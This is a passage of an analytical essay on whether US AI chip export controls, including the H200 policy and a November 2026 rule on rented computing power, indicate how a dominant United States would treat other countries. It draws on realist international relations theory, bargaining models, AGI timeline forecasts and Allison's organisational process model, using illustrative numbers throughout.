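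Reassuring statements are weak evidence, because a domineering government would make them too. Patell and Guest regard diplomatic assurances as cheap talk for this reason, although they think a rival can learn something from statements that stay consistent over a long period. A threat to dominate might be more revealing, since a government that wanted to hide its intentions would avoid making one, but wanting a large lead is not such a threat. Amodei and Aschenbrenner want a large lead too, and both propose to share the benefits afterwards. A stated wish to keep other countries poor or dependent would distinguish a domineering government from a generous one much better, and none of these statements expresses such a wish.

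The present system is narrower than the Diffusion Rule, which applied licensing worldwide and was the broadest of the restrictions. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries that already needed licences before November 2026, and BIS added five more. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that data centres in allied countries can still buy American chips if they stay below the rental threshold.

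The list of restricted countries includes Haiti, Eritrea and the Central African Republic, none of which competes with the United States in AI. They are on the list because BIS reused its existing list of countries under American arms embargoes. A generous government in a hurry might have done the same, and few companies in these countries are likely to rent enough computing power to reach the threshold. Their inclusion is therefore weak evidence that the United States wants to exclude them from AI.

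A government that restricts exports only because of a danger can say what would remove that danger, and its rules would then give excluded countries a way to gain access. The Diffusion Rule, though broad, did this for many countries. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS intended it to give destinations that accepted certain security measures access to the most advanced American models and large clusters of chips. A broad restriction that makes clear how countries can gain access may be less worrying than a narrow one that doesn't.

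The H200 policy's conditions are different. Its testing and security requirements apply to particular sales, and China's government could not end the controls by meeting them. The 25% fee does not address the stated danger, since a chip is equally useful to an army whether or not Washington takes a share of the price. The fee suggests that the administration wanted revenue, which either a generous or a domineering government might want.

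Washington's failure to publish terms for lifting its controls on China is weak evidence of its intentions. Aschenbrenner would make his offer to China only once an American victory was clear, so a government that planned to share later might also say nothing now. Publishing terms that Beijing could meet, and then relaxing the controls when it met them, would be better evidence of generosity. Publishing terms alone would be less convincing, because a domineering government could promise to lift the controls and break its promise once it was strong.

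A government that fears China's army has a direct reason to deny China chips, but it needs another reason to deny them to a country that is not a rival, such as Brazil. BIS based the new licence requirements for the five added countries on the risk of diversion, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce may add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. If smuggled chips do supply around a fifth of China's computing power, the concern about diversion is reasonable, and a generous government could share it.

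Other parts of the November rule are harder to explain by concern about diversion alone. Chip designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify for the "authorized" status open to designers in closer allies and Taiwan, and they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, according to Holland & Knight. Washington has also threatened to impose import restrictions on governments that tolerate evasion. This threat is the part of the rule closest to the coercion that other countries fear from a hegemon, although it concerns the enforcement of export controls and not those countries' wider policies.

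The exemption for American-headquartered companies operating in the five countries has two possible motives. American courts and regulators can reach these companies more easily, and the companies must report their shipments every month, so they may be less likely to divert chips. The exemption also gives them an advantage over local competitors, which would suit a government that hoped to keep AI infrastructure in American hands. BIS's licensing decisions could distinguish the two motives. If a Malaysian-owned data centre offers the same reporting and access to inspectors as an American one, a government worried only about diversion has little reason to refuse it a licence.

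## Changes of leader and of aims

Even if Washington's licensing decisions revealed exactly what the present government wants, the leaders of a dominant United States might want something else. New people may take over before then, or the same people may change their minds. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Realist scholars of international relations, who explain what states do mainly by their power and their fear of one another, have argued for decades that such changes make any state's later conduct unpredictable. If they are right, the carry-over factor is close to zero, and even a very revealing export control would be poor evidence of how a hegemon would act.

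### Why realists distrust forecasts of intentions

Realists start from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them from one another, so each government has to guess what the others intend. Copeland (2003), in *A Realist critique of the English School*, calls the problem of future intentions "even more intractable" than that of present ones. Even if two states are each fairly certain that the other wants only security, they have reason to worry, because a new leader, a revolution, or a change of heart that comes with greater power could make the other aggressive years later. Copeland (2011) raised this "problem of the future" against Charles Glaser, whose theory explains a state's behaviour by its material power, its information about its adversaries' motives, and its own motives.

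Offensive realists think a state should take every opportunity to gain power, in case other states become threats. Defensive realists worry more about present intentions, and warn that hard-line policies provoke other states into arming and forming alliances. But according to Jervis, in *Theories of International Relations*, even defensive realists accept that a state whose intentions are benign today may not stay that way. Sullivan's aim of "as large of a lead as possible" is close to what an offensive realist would advise any government to pursue.

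Constructivists hold that states' interests come from shared ideas and social practice. E-International Relations' *An Ontological Review of Wendt's 'Anarchy Is What States Make of It'* points out that this view can strengthen the realist worry. If domestic politics can remake what a state wants, its future aims are harder to foresee.

John Mearsheimer, an offensive realist at the University of Chicago, applied the argument to China and the United States in a lecture in Sydney in August 2010. In *The Gathering Storm*, Mearsheimer (2010) argues that observers can count a state's weapons but cannot verify its intentions, and that nobody can identify who will run any country's foreign policy in five or ten years. He therefore thinks past behaviour is usually a poor guide to future behaviour. Leaders change, some are more hawkish than others, and changing circumstances make force more or less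 attractive. He learned little from China's peaceful record, because China was then too weak to cause much trouble.

That last objection is weaker for the United States, which has been the strongest state for decades and has had far more freedom to act as it likes. Mearsheimer counted 14 years of American war in the 21 years after the Cold War ended. He thought Chinese leaders who judged by that record would conclude that the United States was "a war-like and dangerous country". The record is more direct evidence about coercion than a chip rule is, although it comes from a period when other nuclear powers could still deter Washington.

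Mearsheimer nevertheless made forecasts. He noted that every American president since the Cold War had professed a commitment to American primacy, and inferred that the United States would probably go to considerable lengths to keep China from becoming too powerful. Twelve years and two changes of president later, the Biden administration imposed the first AI chip controls. Mearsheimer also expected a growing China to try to dominate Asia much as the United States dominates the Western Hemisphere.

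These forecasts are consistent with his scepticism because they are based on a state's position, and he thinks any government in that position would act in much the same way. Someone who accepts this should be pessimistic about a dominant United States whatever its export rules are.

### Rosato and his critics

In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), the political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues that governments cannot know one another's intentions, and that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable basis for judging them. His policy brief on the article, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (Belfer Center, 2015), distinguishes current intentions from future ones.

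Current intentions are hard to know because only a handful of people hold the plans for using force, and they can lie about them, either to hide aggression or to deter attack by feigning it. Rosato thinks these difficulties "pale" beside those of predicting future intentions. New policymakers may bring new ideas, and current ones may rethink their plans when power shifts, technology advances or alliances change. Powerful AI could bring several of these changes at once.

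Rosato allows that past actions can provide insight if the state still has the same leader with the same goals, in the same domestic setting and international environment. Few forecasts about a hegemon could meet all these conditions. Even if dominance came so soon that the leader, goals and domestic setting had changed little, it would transform the international environment.

Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied to Rosato's claims in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (*International Security*, 2015). All four had earlier defended ways in which states can learn about one another. Glaser and Kydd are among the scholars who use game theory to show that a state can sometimes reveal peaceful aims through costly signals, which Copeland describes as actions that an aggressive state would not have taken. In an article for George Washington University (2012), Glaser complains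 that pessimists about China overlook how cooperation can reduce fear, and how geography and technology affect what armies can do. Haas and Owen have both written at length about ideology, which they think affects which states leaders trust.

Rosato rejects both routes. Great powers seldom make arms cuts deep enough to count as a costly signal, because such cuts would leave them vulnerable. States have also failed to agree on which weapons are purely defensive, as at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. On ideology, Rosato counts four other liberal great powers that Germany fought in the First World War, and argues that nationalism makes states suspicious even of those that share their political ideas. He adds that knowing a state's goals does not reveal its intentions, since a state that wants only security may plan to get it by eliminating its rivals.

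In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), Rosato tested his argument on five periods in which great powers seemed to trust each other, including the Anglo-American rapprochement of 1895 to 1906 and the end of the Cold War. According to Irfan's (2023) review, he found that the governments remained acutely uncertain about each other throughout. In his account, Britain stopped competing with the United States because it was short of resources and had more pressing rivals elsewhere, and trust had little to do with it. Irfan accepts most of this but asks how a state can have intentions, which exist in individual minds. A government's plan may depend on many officials who do not leave together, so it could continue under a new leader.

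Rosato's arguments mostly concern whether a government can be confident about another's intentions. A restriction can be evidence, in the sense of the likelihood ratio, without making an observer confident. In the earlier example where generous governments seldom restrict, a restriction raised the observer's forecast for the government two changes later by 16.6 points, to about 67% if it began at 50%. The observer learned something but was still far from sure what that government would do. Rosato gives good reasons to set the carry-over factor well below 1. To show that it is zero, he would have to show that a domineering government is no more likely than a generous one to have a domineering successor. The fact that leaders sometimes change course does not establish that.

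### How much risk of a change a rival can bear

Whether a rival can live with this uncertainty depends on what it stands to lose. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival attacks once its expected loss from being overpowered exceeds the cost of war. Suppose it has become convinced that the present government is restrained, so that the only danger is a later turn to aggression. Let *p* be the probability of such a turn before dominance, *c* the cost of war and *L* the loss from domination. The rival then stays at peace only if

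***p* ≤ *c* / *L***

If the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from domination, it can accept up to a 10% chance that the government will turn aggressive. The *p* in the formula covers the whole period before dominance, so small risks add up. If each change of government carries a 4% chance of a turn to aggression, and an aggressive government stays aggressive, the total risk is 4% after one change, 7.8% after two and 11.5% after three (1 − 0.96³). After three changes the risk exceeds the limit, so the rival would prefer war even if it trusts the present government completely. To keep the total within 10% over five changes, the risk at each could be no more than about 2.1%.

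The limit is tighter if the rival has any doubt about the present government. If it is only 95% sure that the government is restrained, the 5% doubt uses half of its 10% allowance before any change of government, and the total passes 10% at the second change.

But governments can also become milder, which the model leaves out. If an aggressive government had a 20% chance of turning restrained at each change, the total risk after three changes would be 9.4%, and it would exceed the limit only at the fourth. All these numbers are illustrative.

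The formula also helps explain why states sometimes accept a rival's rise without trusting it. Britain had little to fear from an America an ocean away, so its *L* was small, and a war in the Western Hemisphere would have been expensive. Britain could have thought a later American turn to aggression fairly likely and still had no reason to fight. A government that expected AI to give Washington power over its survival would have a much larger *L* and tolerate much less risk.

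Patell and Guest present the threshold as a way their earlier solution, a penalty for exploiting dominance, can fail. In the earlier example, exploiting dominance was worth 50 to an aggressive government and carried a penalty of 70. If that penalty still applied, a government that had turned aggressive would lose by exploiting its position, whatever its predecessors had been like. The threshold therefore matters for the penalty only if new leaders value domination at more than 70 or can escape the penalty. It also applies to reassurance that depends only on what the rival believes about the present leaders.

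Open chip sales might convince Beijing that the current president was generous, but they would impose no penalty on a later president who was not. A restriction that signals bad intentions would likewise not bind a later president, though it could still affect later conduct if it made exclusion easier.

Patell and Guest suggest that continuing diplomacy could help, because each new government would have to renew the reassurance and its rival could watch for a change of tone. They also expect dominance to be so far outside any official's experience that adversaries may assume the worst by default. A rival that did so would set *p* high regardless of who was in office.

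### What happens when leaders change

In *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (2015), Michaela Mattes, Brett Ashley Leeds and Royce Carroll found that countries' votes in the United Nations General Assembly changed more when a new leader relied on different social groups than the previous leader did, as when a party backed by trade unions replaces one backed by business. Votes changed less when the new leader relied on the same groups. The difference was larger in countries that were not democracies.

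*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) found a similar pattern in military alliances. When a new leader with different supporters came to power, a non-democracy became more likely to break an alliance before it was due to end. Such changes made much less difference in democracies.

Sanctions are closer to export controls. Fiona McGillivray and Allan Stam's *Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions* (2004) used 47 episodes to estimate how a change of leader affected the chance that sanctions would end. It found that a new leader strongly affected how long sanctions lasted in non-democracies, but it found no relationship in democracies. If export controls behave like sanctions, an American election should not be expected to end them.

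These studies support the institutional view because they suggest that an elected government often keeps its predecessor's commitments even when different voters put it in power. However, 47 episodes is a small sample for comparing types of regime. The studies also measure whether a policy lasted, which does not show whether the disposition behind it did. A generous president might keep a domineering predecessor's sanctions because the target had not changed its behaviour, or because lifting them would look weak. A democracy that changes little could also be consistently aggressive, and Rosato argues that democracies are no more peaceful than other states.

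Danielle Lupton's research is more helpful to realists. In *Reputation for Resolve* (2020), she uses survey experiments and historical case studies, including Eisenhower's and Kennedy's dealings with the Soviet Union, to argue that leaders acquire their own reputations for standing firm. Foreign governments form these impressions early, from what a new leader says and does. If they judge generosity the same way, Beijing would learn less about the next president from today's controls than from that president's first months. But Lupton's evidence concerns what observers believe about a leader's resolve, and observers can be wrong to treat a new leader as a fresh start.

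American chip policy fits neither pattern neatly. The licence requirement for advanced chips going to China survived the change of party in January 2025, as McGillivray and Stam would expect, but the Diffusion Rule did not. Some of the sharpest changes, those over the H20 and the H200, came without any change of president. New leaders, whom some realists stress, may therefore be the less important source of change, at least for the terms of a policy. The second route in Rosato's account, in which the same people rethink their plans, has affected American chip sales as much as any election has.

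### Who will be in office

The present presidential term ends on 20 January 2029, and the Constitution bars Donald Trump from being elected again. If the United States became dominant before that date, the administration behind the present restrictions would decide how to use that dominance. The objection that the country's leaders will have changed by then would not apply, at least at first.

Forecasters disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, was August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a more demanding version. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, from April and May 2026, of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. The median estimate was an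 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that "AGI" exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The institute's definition is much stricter than Metaculus's weaker one, since the AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

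Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are closer to the short end. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, they estimate that the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If that rate held from April 2026 until the next inauguration, models could then handle tasks about 160 to 300 times as long. Forecasters disagree about whether the trend can last that long.

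The table applies the illustrative numbers used so far to each median date. It counts presidential inaugurations starting in 2029 and assumes a 4% chance at each that an aggressive government replaces a restrained one. The last column starts with the 5.9-point rise in belief that a restriction caused in the case where generous governments usually restrict too, and multiplies it by a carry-over factor of 0.8 at each inauguration.

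| Forecast | Median date | Inaugurations by then | Chance of a turn to aggression | Change in the forecast after a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2028 | 0 | 0% | up 5.9 points |
| Metaculus, general AI | October 2032 | 1 | 4% | up 4.7 points |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047 | 5 | 18.5% | up 1.9 points |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | 6 | 21.7% | up 1.5 points |

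Someone who expects general AI in 2032 should give today's restrictions about three times as much weight as someone who expects it in 2050. But even if nobody left office, the restrictions would raise the forecast by only 5.9 points, because both types of government would usually have imposed them. Short timelines weaken the objection that leaders will change, but not the objection that any leader would restrict exports.

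The counts are rough, because an inauguration can return the same president and a president can die or resign between elections. A more serious problem is that the dates are for general AI, while dominance would come later, if at all. Patell and Guest stress that a decisive strategic advantage may not be technically possible, since the leading state would also have to ensure that retaliation could not do it unacceptable damage. Even if the weaker forecast is right, a laboratory result would have less than six months, from August 2028 to the end of the present term, to become that kind of military power. Dominance therefore looks unlikely under the present administration on any of these forecasts, though it does not seem far-fetched under the next one on the shorter forecasts.

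A short timeline to dominance also does not protect the rival from later changes of government. Suppose the United States became dominant in late 2028 and a rival expected to catch up twelve years later. Three inaugurations would fall in between, in 2029, 2033 and 2037. At 4% each, the risk would again reach 11.5%, above the rival's 10% limit, even though the rival knew the government that first became dominant. If the rival expected to catch up within six years, it would face only two inaugurations, and the risk would stay below the limit. Patell and Guest make the related point that if dominance is temporary, reassurance need only last until the strategic situation changes.

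### If someone else becomes dominant

All of this assumes that the American government would be the hegemon. But American companies are building the most capable AI systems, and one of them might control the decisive system without taking orders from Washington. Export controls would then be evidence about the wrong actor, and the company's own record, such as whom it sells to and which restrictions it lobbies for, would be more useful. For Anthropic, Amodei's proposal to use export controls against adversaries and share benefits with supporters would be better evidence than a Commerce Department rule.

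Patell and Guest think the distinction between companies and government matters less than it seems. The government can buy powerful AI from companies that remain independent, and has already awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million for military AI. It may also become more closely involved with these companies as their systems become more important. Foreign governments may believe the companies and the government are linked even if they are not. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power.

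These are good reasons to focus on the government when the fear is military coercion. They are weaker when the fear is exclusion from the best AI, because a company can refuse foreign customers without any order from Washington. The third reason explains why Beijing might react to a company's progress as if it were the state's, but Beijing's mistaken belief would not make the company behave like the Commerce Department.

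An observer can allow for this by multiplying the change in the forecast by the probability that the American government would be the dominant actor. If that probability is 60%, and a restriction provides no evidence about how anyone else would act, the 4.7 points in the table's second row become 2.8.

China might become dominant instead. Mearsheimer would expect it to behave much as the United States has and to give other states similar orders, since he thinks China would want to "dictate the boundaries of acceptable behavior" to its neighbours. He also doubts that any state can dominate the whole world, because projecting military power across oceans is so hard. AI would have to remove that obstacle to make global dominance possible.

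American restrictions could affect the disposition of China's leaders, though they reveal nothing about it. Mearsheimer thinks the Chinese remember what happened when Japan was powerful and China weak, and how the United States exploited that weakness in the early twentieth century with its "Open Door" policy. Years without the best chips could add to those grievances, and a dominant China might then be less willing to share its AI with the United States than if Washington had kept selling.

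## Changes of incentive once a state is dominant

If the United States becomes dominant while the leaders who restrict chips today are still in office with the same aims, they might still act differently, because people with fixed aims make different choices when the drawbacks and dangers change. A shopkeeper in a town with ten shops may charge fair prices only because customers can go next door. If the other nine close, the shopkeeper may raise prices without being any greedier than before.

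### The power-shift problem

How the United States acts now, while other states can retaliate, may not show how it would act once AI had freed it from most of that pressure. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Powerful AI could also make the economy grow so much that incentives that seem large today become trivial.

A change of incentives is a separate problem from a change of leaders or aims. Even if the carry-over factor were at its maximum of 1, meaning that a government's disposition was certain to last, a forecast of its acts could still be wrong. Patell and Guest cite the political scientist Robert Powell, who showed in 2006 that a shift in power can make bargaining collapse into war even when two states know everything about each other. The weakening state may understand its rival's present aims perfectly and still fear what the rival will be able to do later.

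The problem undermines some ways of making a promise credible. Patell and Guest discuss one in which the United States would place assets with a third party and forfeit them if it attacked a rival. But a sum that Congress would hesitate to approve today might be trivial to a country with powerful AI. They suggest pledging payments that grow with the economy, or assets that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. The United States could also keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them. A dominant state might take its assets back by force, although it would have to strike the rival and the host at the same time.

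Present openness is doubtful evidence of how a dominant state would behave, because the incentives behind it may change. Protests from companies and allies have limited American controls, but a president with an economy ten times as large might ignore them. Washington approved H200 sales in return for a quarter of the proceeds, and a government with little use for the money would have one less reason to sell.

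### Why a hegemon might share

If the United States became so strong that no Chinese weapon could threaten it, much of BIS's justification for the controls would no longer apply. A dominant state might then treat many more uses of AI as small threats, as BIS already does with recommender systems.

Generosity would also cost less relative to output. If an economy grew tenfold, an aid programme that had taken 1% of its output would take 0.1%. Sharing knowledge would take even less from the giver, because a country that uses another's drug design does not stop the inventor from using it. Patell and Guest add that a hegemon would still have some reason to care about its reputation. The United States might prefer to be "a beacon of prosperity" rather than a tyrant, especially if it could keep its position just by growing and innovating faster than its adversaries. But they doubt that this alone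 would make a promise of restraint credible.

The argument that abundance would lead a dominant state to share has two weaknesses. Abundance makes it cheap to withhold as well as to give, since lost sales matter less to a very rich country. Low cost also doesn't give a state a motive to share, as rich countries show by providing much less foreign aid than they could afford.

Relative power also cannot become abundant, because only one country can be the strongest. A hegemon could give away medicines without weakening its position, while giving away its most capable AI might create a rival. It could also share less capable or restricted AI, such as older models, systems that only do medical research, or remote access that it could monitor and cut off. Other countries would benefit from these, but they would depend on the hegemon's continued goodwill. Abundance is therefore a good reason to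 expect a hegemon to share benefits, but it gives little reason to expect the hegemon to share the means of producing them.

### Why a hegemon might go on excluding

States usually keep promises to one another partly because they will deal with each other again and can punish a breach. Patell and Guest point out that a hegemon might become too powerful for this to constrain it at all. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the United States.

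Competition restrains Washington too, because countries it refuses can turn to Chinese companies, as advocates of diffusion warn. If American AI were so far ahead that no Chinese company offered a real alternative, this reason to sell would disappear, and Washington could refuse access or charge more without losing customers to a competitor.

A dominant state might also worry about losing its lead. In Patell and Guest's model, only an aggressive state is worse off because of this fear, but they presume that a restrained one would also see some risk that its rival could catch up and that competition could become more unstable.

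*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to take that fear seriously. It argues that present cybersecurity cannot stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model's weights, so a rival able to use and improve the stolen model could always catch up. The rival would still need chips to run it, so a leader whose models leaked might value its chip controls even more. The paper also predicts that states that fear subjection by AI will consider sabotage and armed attack. A country facing such attacks would hardly feel safe enough to lift its restrictions.

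The paper also concludes that a decisive lead is unlikely in the first place. If theft were that easy, there might be no hegemon whose conduct we could forecast. The relevant case lies in between, where a state has become dominant but has reason to think its dominance could end.

### States that seek security and states that seek gain

Whether a dominant state would loosen its restrictions depends on why it imposed them. Glaser distinguishes states that want only security from "greedy" states, which want to expand for reasons other than security. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), he explains that he avoids the usual words "expansionist" and "aggressive" because they blur the two motives. A state may expand because it feels insecure, and a greedy state may also want security.

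Whether a state is greedy or insecure changes how others should respond. According to *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024), the standard advice is to deter a greedy state by building up one's own military and weakening the state's economy. An insecure state is harder to handle because of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. Chip controls can create this problem. Washington may want only to keep China's army from gaining better weapons, while Beijing sees a stronger country trying to keep it weak.

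We can compare the two kinds of state by assuming that a government denies a country AI whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The benefits are greater security and, for a greedy state, other gains such as profit or influence. The drawbacks are lost sales, retaliation and a worse reputation. The numbers in the table are invented, and the greedy state's other gains are always worth 8.

| Situation | Security gained by excluding | Cost of excluding | Security-seeking state | Greedy state |
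|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, with a strong rival | 10 | 6 | Excludes (10 against 6) | Excludes (18 against 6) |
| Dominant and safe | 1 | 2 | Allows access (1 against 2) | Excludes (9 against 2) |
| Dominant, but a rival could catch up | 10 | 2 | Excludes (10 against 2) | Excludes (18 against 2) |

A security-seeking state and a greedy state would impose the same export restriction today but act in opposite ways once dominant and safe. The security-seeking state would no longer have a reason to exclude other countries, while the greedy state would lose most of what had held it back. Today's restriction alone therefore doesn't show which conduct to expect. If the state excluded others even when it was safe, its motives would be clear, but by then other countries could do little about them.

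The security-seeking state would not necessarily change its policy. If dominance cut the cost of excluding to 0.5, the remaining security gain of 1 would be enough to keep the restriction in place. Dominance reduces both the need for exclusion and its cost, so the outcome depends on which falls further. Glaser also notes that a state that wants only security can see value in expansion when it faces a greedy rival. A frightened hegemon that believed China was greedy might use a temporary advantage to ensure that China never caught up.

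Real governments may act from both fear and greed. Glaser argued in 1992 that the standard models of rivalry leave out "insecure greedy states". So evidence that Washington sincerely fears Chinese weapons would not show that fear was its only motive, and any other motives would remain after the fear was gone.

Beijing may judge American motives more harshly than Washington expects. Glaser, following the political scientist Andrew Kydd, observes that two states that want only security can still fall into a spiral of hostility. This can happen if one thinks the other might already feel safe, because a state that feels safe and still arms itself looks greedy. Chinese leaders who believe Washington knows China is no danger to it would see the chip controls as a sign of greed, even if American officials were afraid of China.

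In his George Washington University article, Glaser was optimistic about China and the United States because the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons make both countries easy to defend. If the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage, China would lose this protection and the United States would keep it. By Glaser's reasoning, a dominant United States that wanted only security should have less need for exclusion than it has now.

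### Sharing while the laggard can still race

Washington might share out of self-interest, to persuade a rival not to compete. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use a mathematical model to examine when such a bargain would hold without any authority to enforce it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs.

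The model has two states, a leader and a laggard, which accumulate AI knowledge one discovery at a time. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs money, may produce a discovery, and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Any discovery beyond what either state already knows might turn out to be "transformative AI", which benefits the state that makes it first and harms the other in every later period. Until one state makes that discovery, the leader can share some of its knowledge at the end of each period. Stafford and Trager count abstaining from export controls as one way of sharing.

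If the states ignore each other's past behaviour, they may race. If they respond to it, they can also keep a bargain in which the laggard does no research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either breaks the terms, the bargain ends for good and both return to what they would have done without a deal, such as racing. If the bargain holds, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard receives a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

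The bargain can hold because it keeps the gap the same size. The laggard remains as able to resume the race as it was at the start, so the leader always has something to lose by cheating.

The bargain depends on the size of the gap, however. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, it works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If the laggard is one behind, its chance of winning is good enough that it would rather race. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing. They call this the Goldilocks effect.

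In the example, each discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone and 0.45 to each state if both have it. By withholding one discovery, the leader gains 0.45 in each remaining period of the race. The laggard then resumes its research, and its accidents cost the leader 0.25 per period on average. The leader therefore does better by breaking the bargain if the laggard is too far behind to win. The leader keeps its word when the gap is small, because a closer laggard might win and the difference between winning and losing is 5 in every later period.

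Higher stakes can therefore make sharing easier. When Stafford and Trager reduce the loser's penalty from 4 per period to 1, the bargain fails at every gap, because the leader no longer fears the race enough to share in order to avoid it.

The exception is when a laggard's accidents would do the leader great harm. In this example, if they reduced the leader's payoff by more than 0.45 per period, the leader would keep sharing however far ahead it was. Fear of accidents could persist after a race ends, and a dominant state might give other countries safe AI to discourage them from building dangerous systems of their own. But the same fear could also lead it to deny them chips so that they couldn't build such systems.

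The leader could pay the laggard in money instead, which is closer to what advocates of sharing AI's benefits have in mind. The gap then widens with every discovery, and the leader becomes willing to pay less and less. If the laggard would eventually be too far behind to bother racing, the leader could stop paying at that point. The laggard would foresee this and start racing just before, so the leader would stop paying earlier still, and so on until neither would agree to the deal in the first place. Such deals fail when discoveries come quickly, but when they come slowly, the payments may last long enough to satisfy the laggard. A single large payment fails because the laggard could take the money and keep racing.

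In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader does not share its last discovery, and no one can act after transformative AI arrives. They assume this to keep the model manageable, so it does not prove that a winner would refuse to share. But the threat that made the leader share during the race would be gone. Under the lead-then-share plan, a promise to share afterwards would have to rely on the winner's generosity, or on a penalty for breaking it that could still hurt a dominant state.

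Aschenbrenner's offer to China would come just when, in the model, the leader has the least reason to honour it. Sharing technology during the race would be more dependable because the laggard keeps what it has learned even if the leader later changes its mind. Chip controls work against such a bargain because they slow the laggard and can widen the gap beyond the point where the leader gains by sharing. They could therefore make later sharing less likely even if the government that imposed them was sincerely generous.

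The model leaves out war and sabotage, which would give a laggard other ways to put pressure on the leader. But the threat of a preventive war would also lose its force once the leader became dominant.

### Exclude while threatened

The restrictions may show only that Washington excludes countries while it feels threatened. A security-seeking government and a greedy one could both do this, so the pattern does not show which type Washington is. It would still help predict the conduct of a dominant power that continued to feel threatened.

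In the earlier example, threatened governments restrict with probability 0.95 if domineering and 0.75 if generous, so a restriction leaves the observer 55.9% sure that the government is domineering. Suppose that, once safe, a domineering government would still exclude with probability 0.9 but a generous one with probability only 0.1. If the government's type does not change, the observer should put the chance of exclusion at about 86% if the government feels threatened once dominant and 55% if it feels safe.

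If the hegemon has an 80% chance of feeling threatened, the overall forecast is 80%. If that chance is only 20%, the forecast falls to 61%. Seeing the restriction raises these forecasts by only two to four percentage points. In this example, knowing whether a hegemon would feel safe is therefore much more useful than knowing that Washington restricts chips today.

How safe a dominant state felt would depend partly on what it counted as a threat. A state that feared only a rival's army might feel safe once it was dominant. But BIS also names cyber-espionage and disinformation as dangers, and a much weaker country could still attempt both. A government that excluded other countries over every such possibility might never feel safe enough to stop excluding them.

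How the United States treats weaker countries now may be a better guide to its conduct as a dominant power than how it treats China. If it became dominant, every other country would be weak compared with it, as Malaysia and Brazil already are. The comparison is still imperfect, because the restrictions on those two countries are driven by a fear of diversion to China, which might fade if China were no longer a serious rival.

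## Bureaucratic routine and institutional continuity

Defenders of the institutional view think governments seldom decide from scratch what to do, and are therefore easier to predict when leaders and incentives change. When a company asks to sell chips abroad, officials check the chip against a threshold and the buyer's country against a list. Many of those officials, thresholds and lists were in place under the previous president.

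The view rests on three claims. Organisations mostly repeat what they did before. The people who shape foreign policy, and the beliefs they share, outlast presidents. Export controls also create offices, laws and supporters that make the controls hard to remove. If these claims are right, a state that excludes other countries now will probably go on excluding them.

An official who refuses a chip licence because the rules require it would do so whether the government is generous or domineering. Present restrictions could therefore be good evidence that a later government will deny China the best chips, but poor evidence that it will threaten China or withhold medicines, which chip-licensing officials do not handle.

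### Allison's organisational process model

The claim that organisations repeat themselves draws heavily on the work of the political scientist Graham Allison. In 1969 he published a study of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. Most analysts explained such events as if each government were one person choosing the best means to its ends. Allison proposed an alternative, the organisational process model, in which a government is a loose collection of organisations, each with its own priorities and routines, under a few leaders.

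Routines let large numbers of people act together without working everything out each time. An army or a licensing office combines its standard procedures into programmes that its staff know how to carry out. Leaders can choose which organisation runs which programme, but can rarely get one that nobody has prepared. In Allison's account, the Russian Tsar could order full mobilisation in 1914 or none at all, because his army had no programme for a partial one. Franklin Roosevelt complained that trying to change the Navy was like punching a feather bed, which ended up just as it was before.

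Allison concluded from this that the best explanation of what an organisation does at time *t* is what it did at *t* − 1, and that "the prediction of *t* + 1 is *t*". He expected small changes at each step, so the forecast is that next year's policy will be close to this year's.

Allison also wrote that organisations may change substantially after a long shortage of money or a dramatic failure, when outsiders demand reform and new people take over. A sudden increase in money can also bring change, but organisations usually spend it on things they already wanted. A state that became dominant through AI would resemble an organisation with a lot of new money and no dramatic failure. Allison's model suggests that its export-control officials would use their new resources to enforce the existing rules better, unless a leader was determined to do something else.

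American chip policy fits the model in some respects. When Trump decided to let Chinese companies buy H200s, officials kept the licence requirement and changed how they would review applications. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power also relies on familiar tools, including a licence requirement, a performance threshold and an existing list of countries. But the Bureau of Industry and Security described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so the agency that runs the controls did not decide alone to extend them. The 25% share of H200 proceeds is also hard to explain as routine, because licensing officials ordinarily grant or refuse permission without taking a cut of the sale.

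### What past behaviour leaves unexplained

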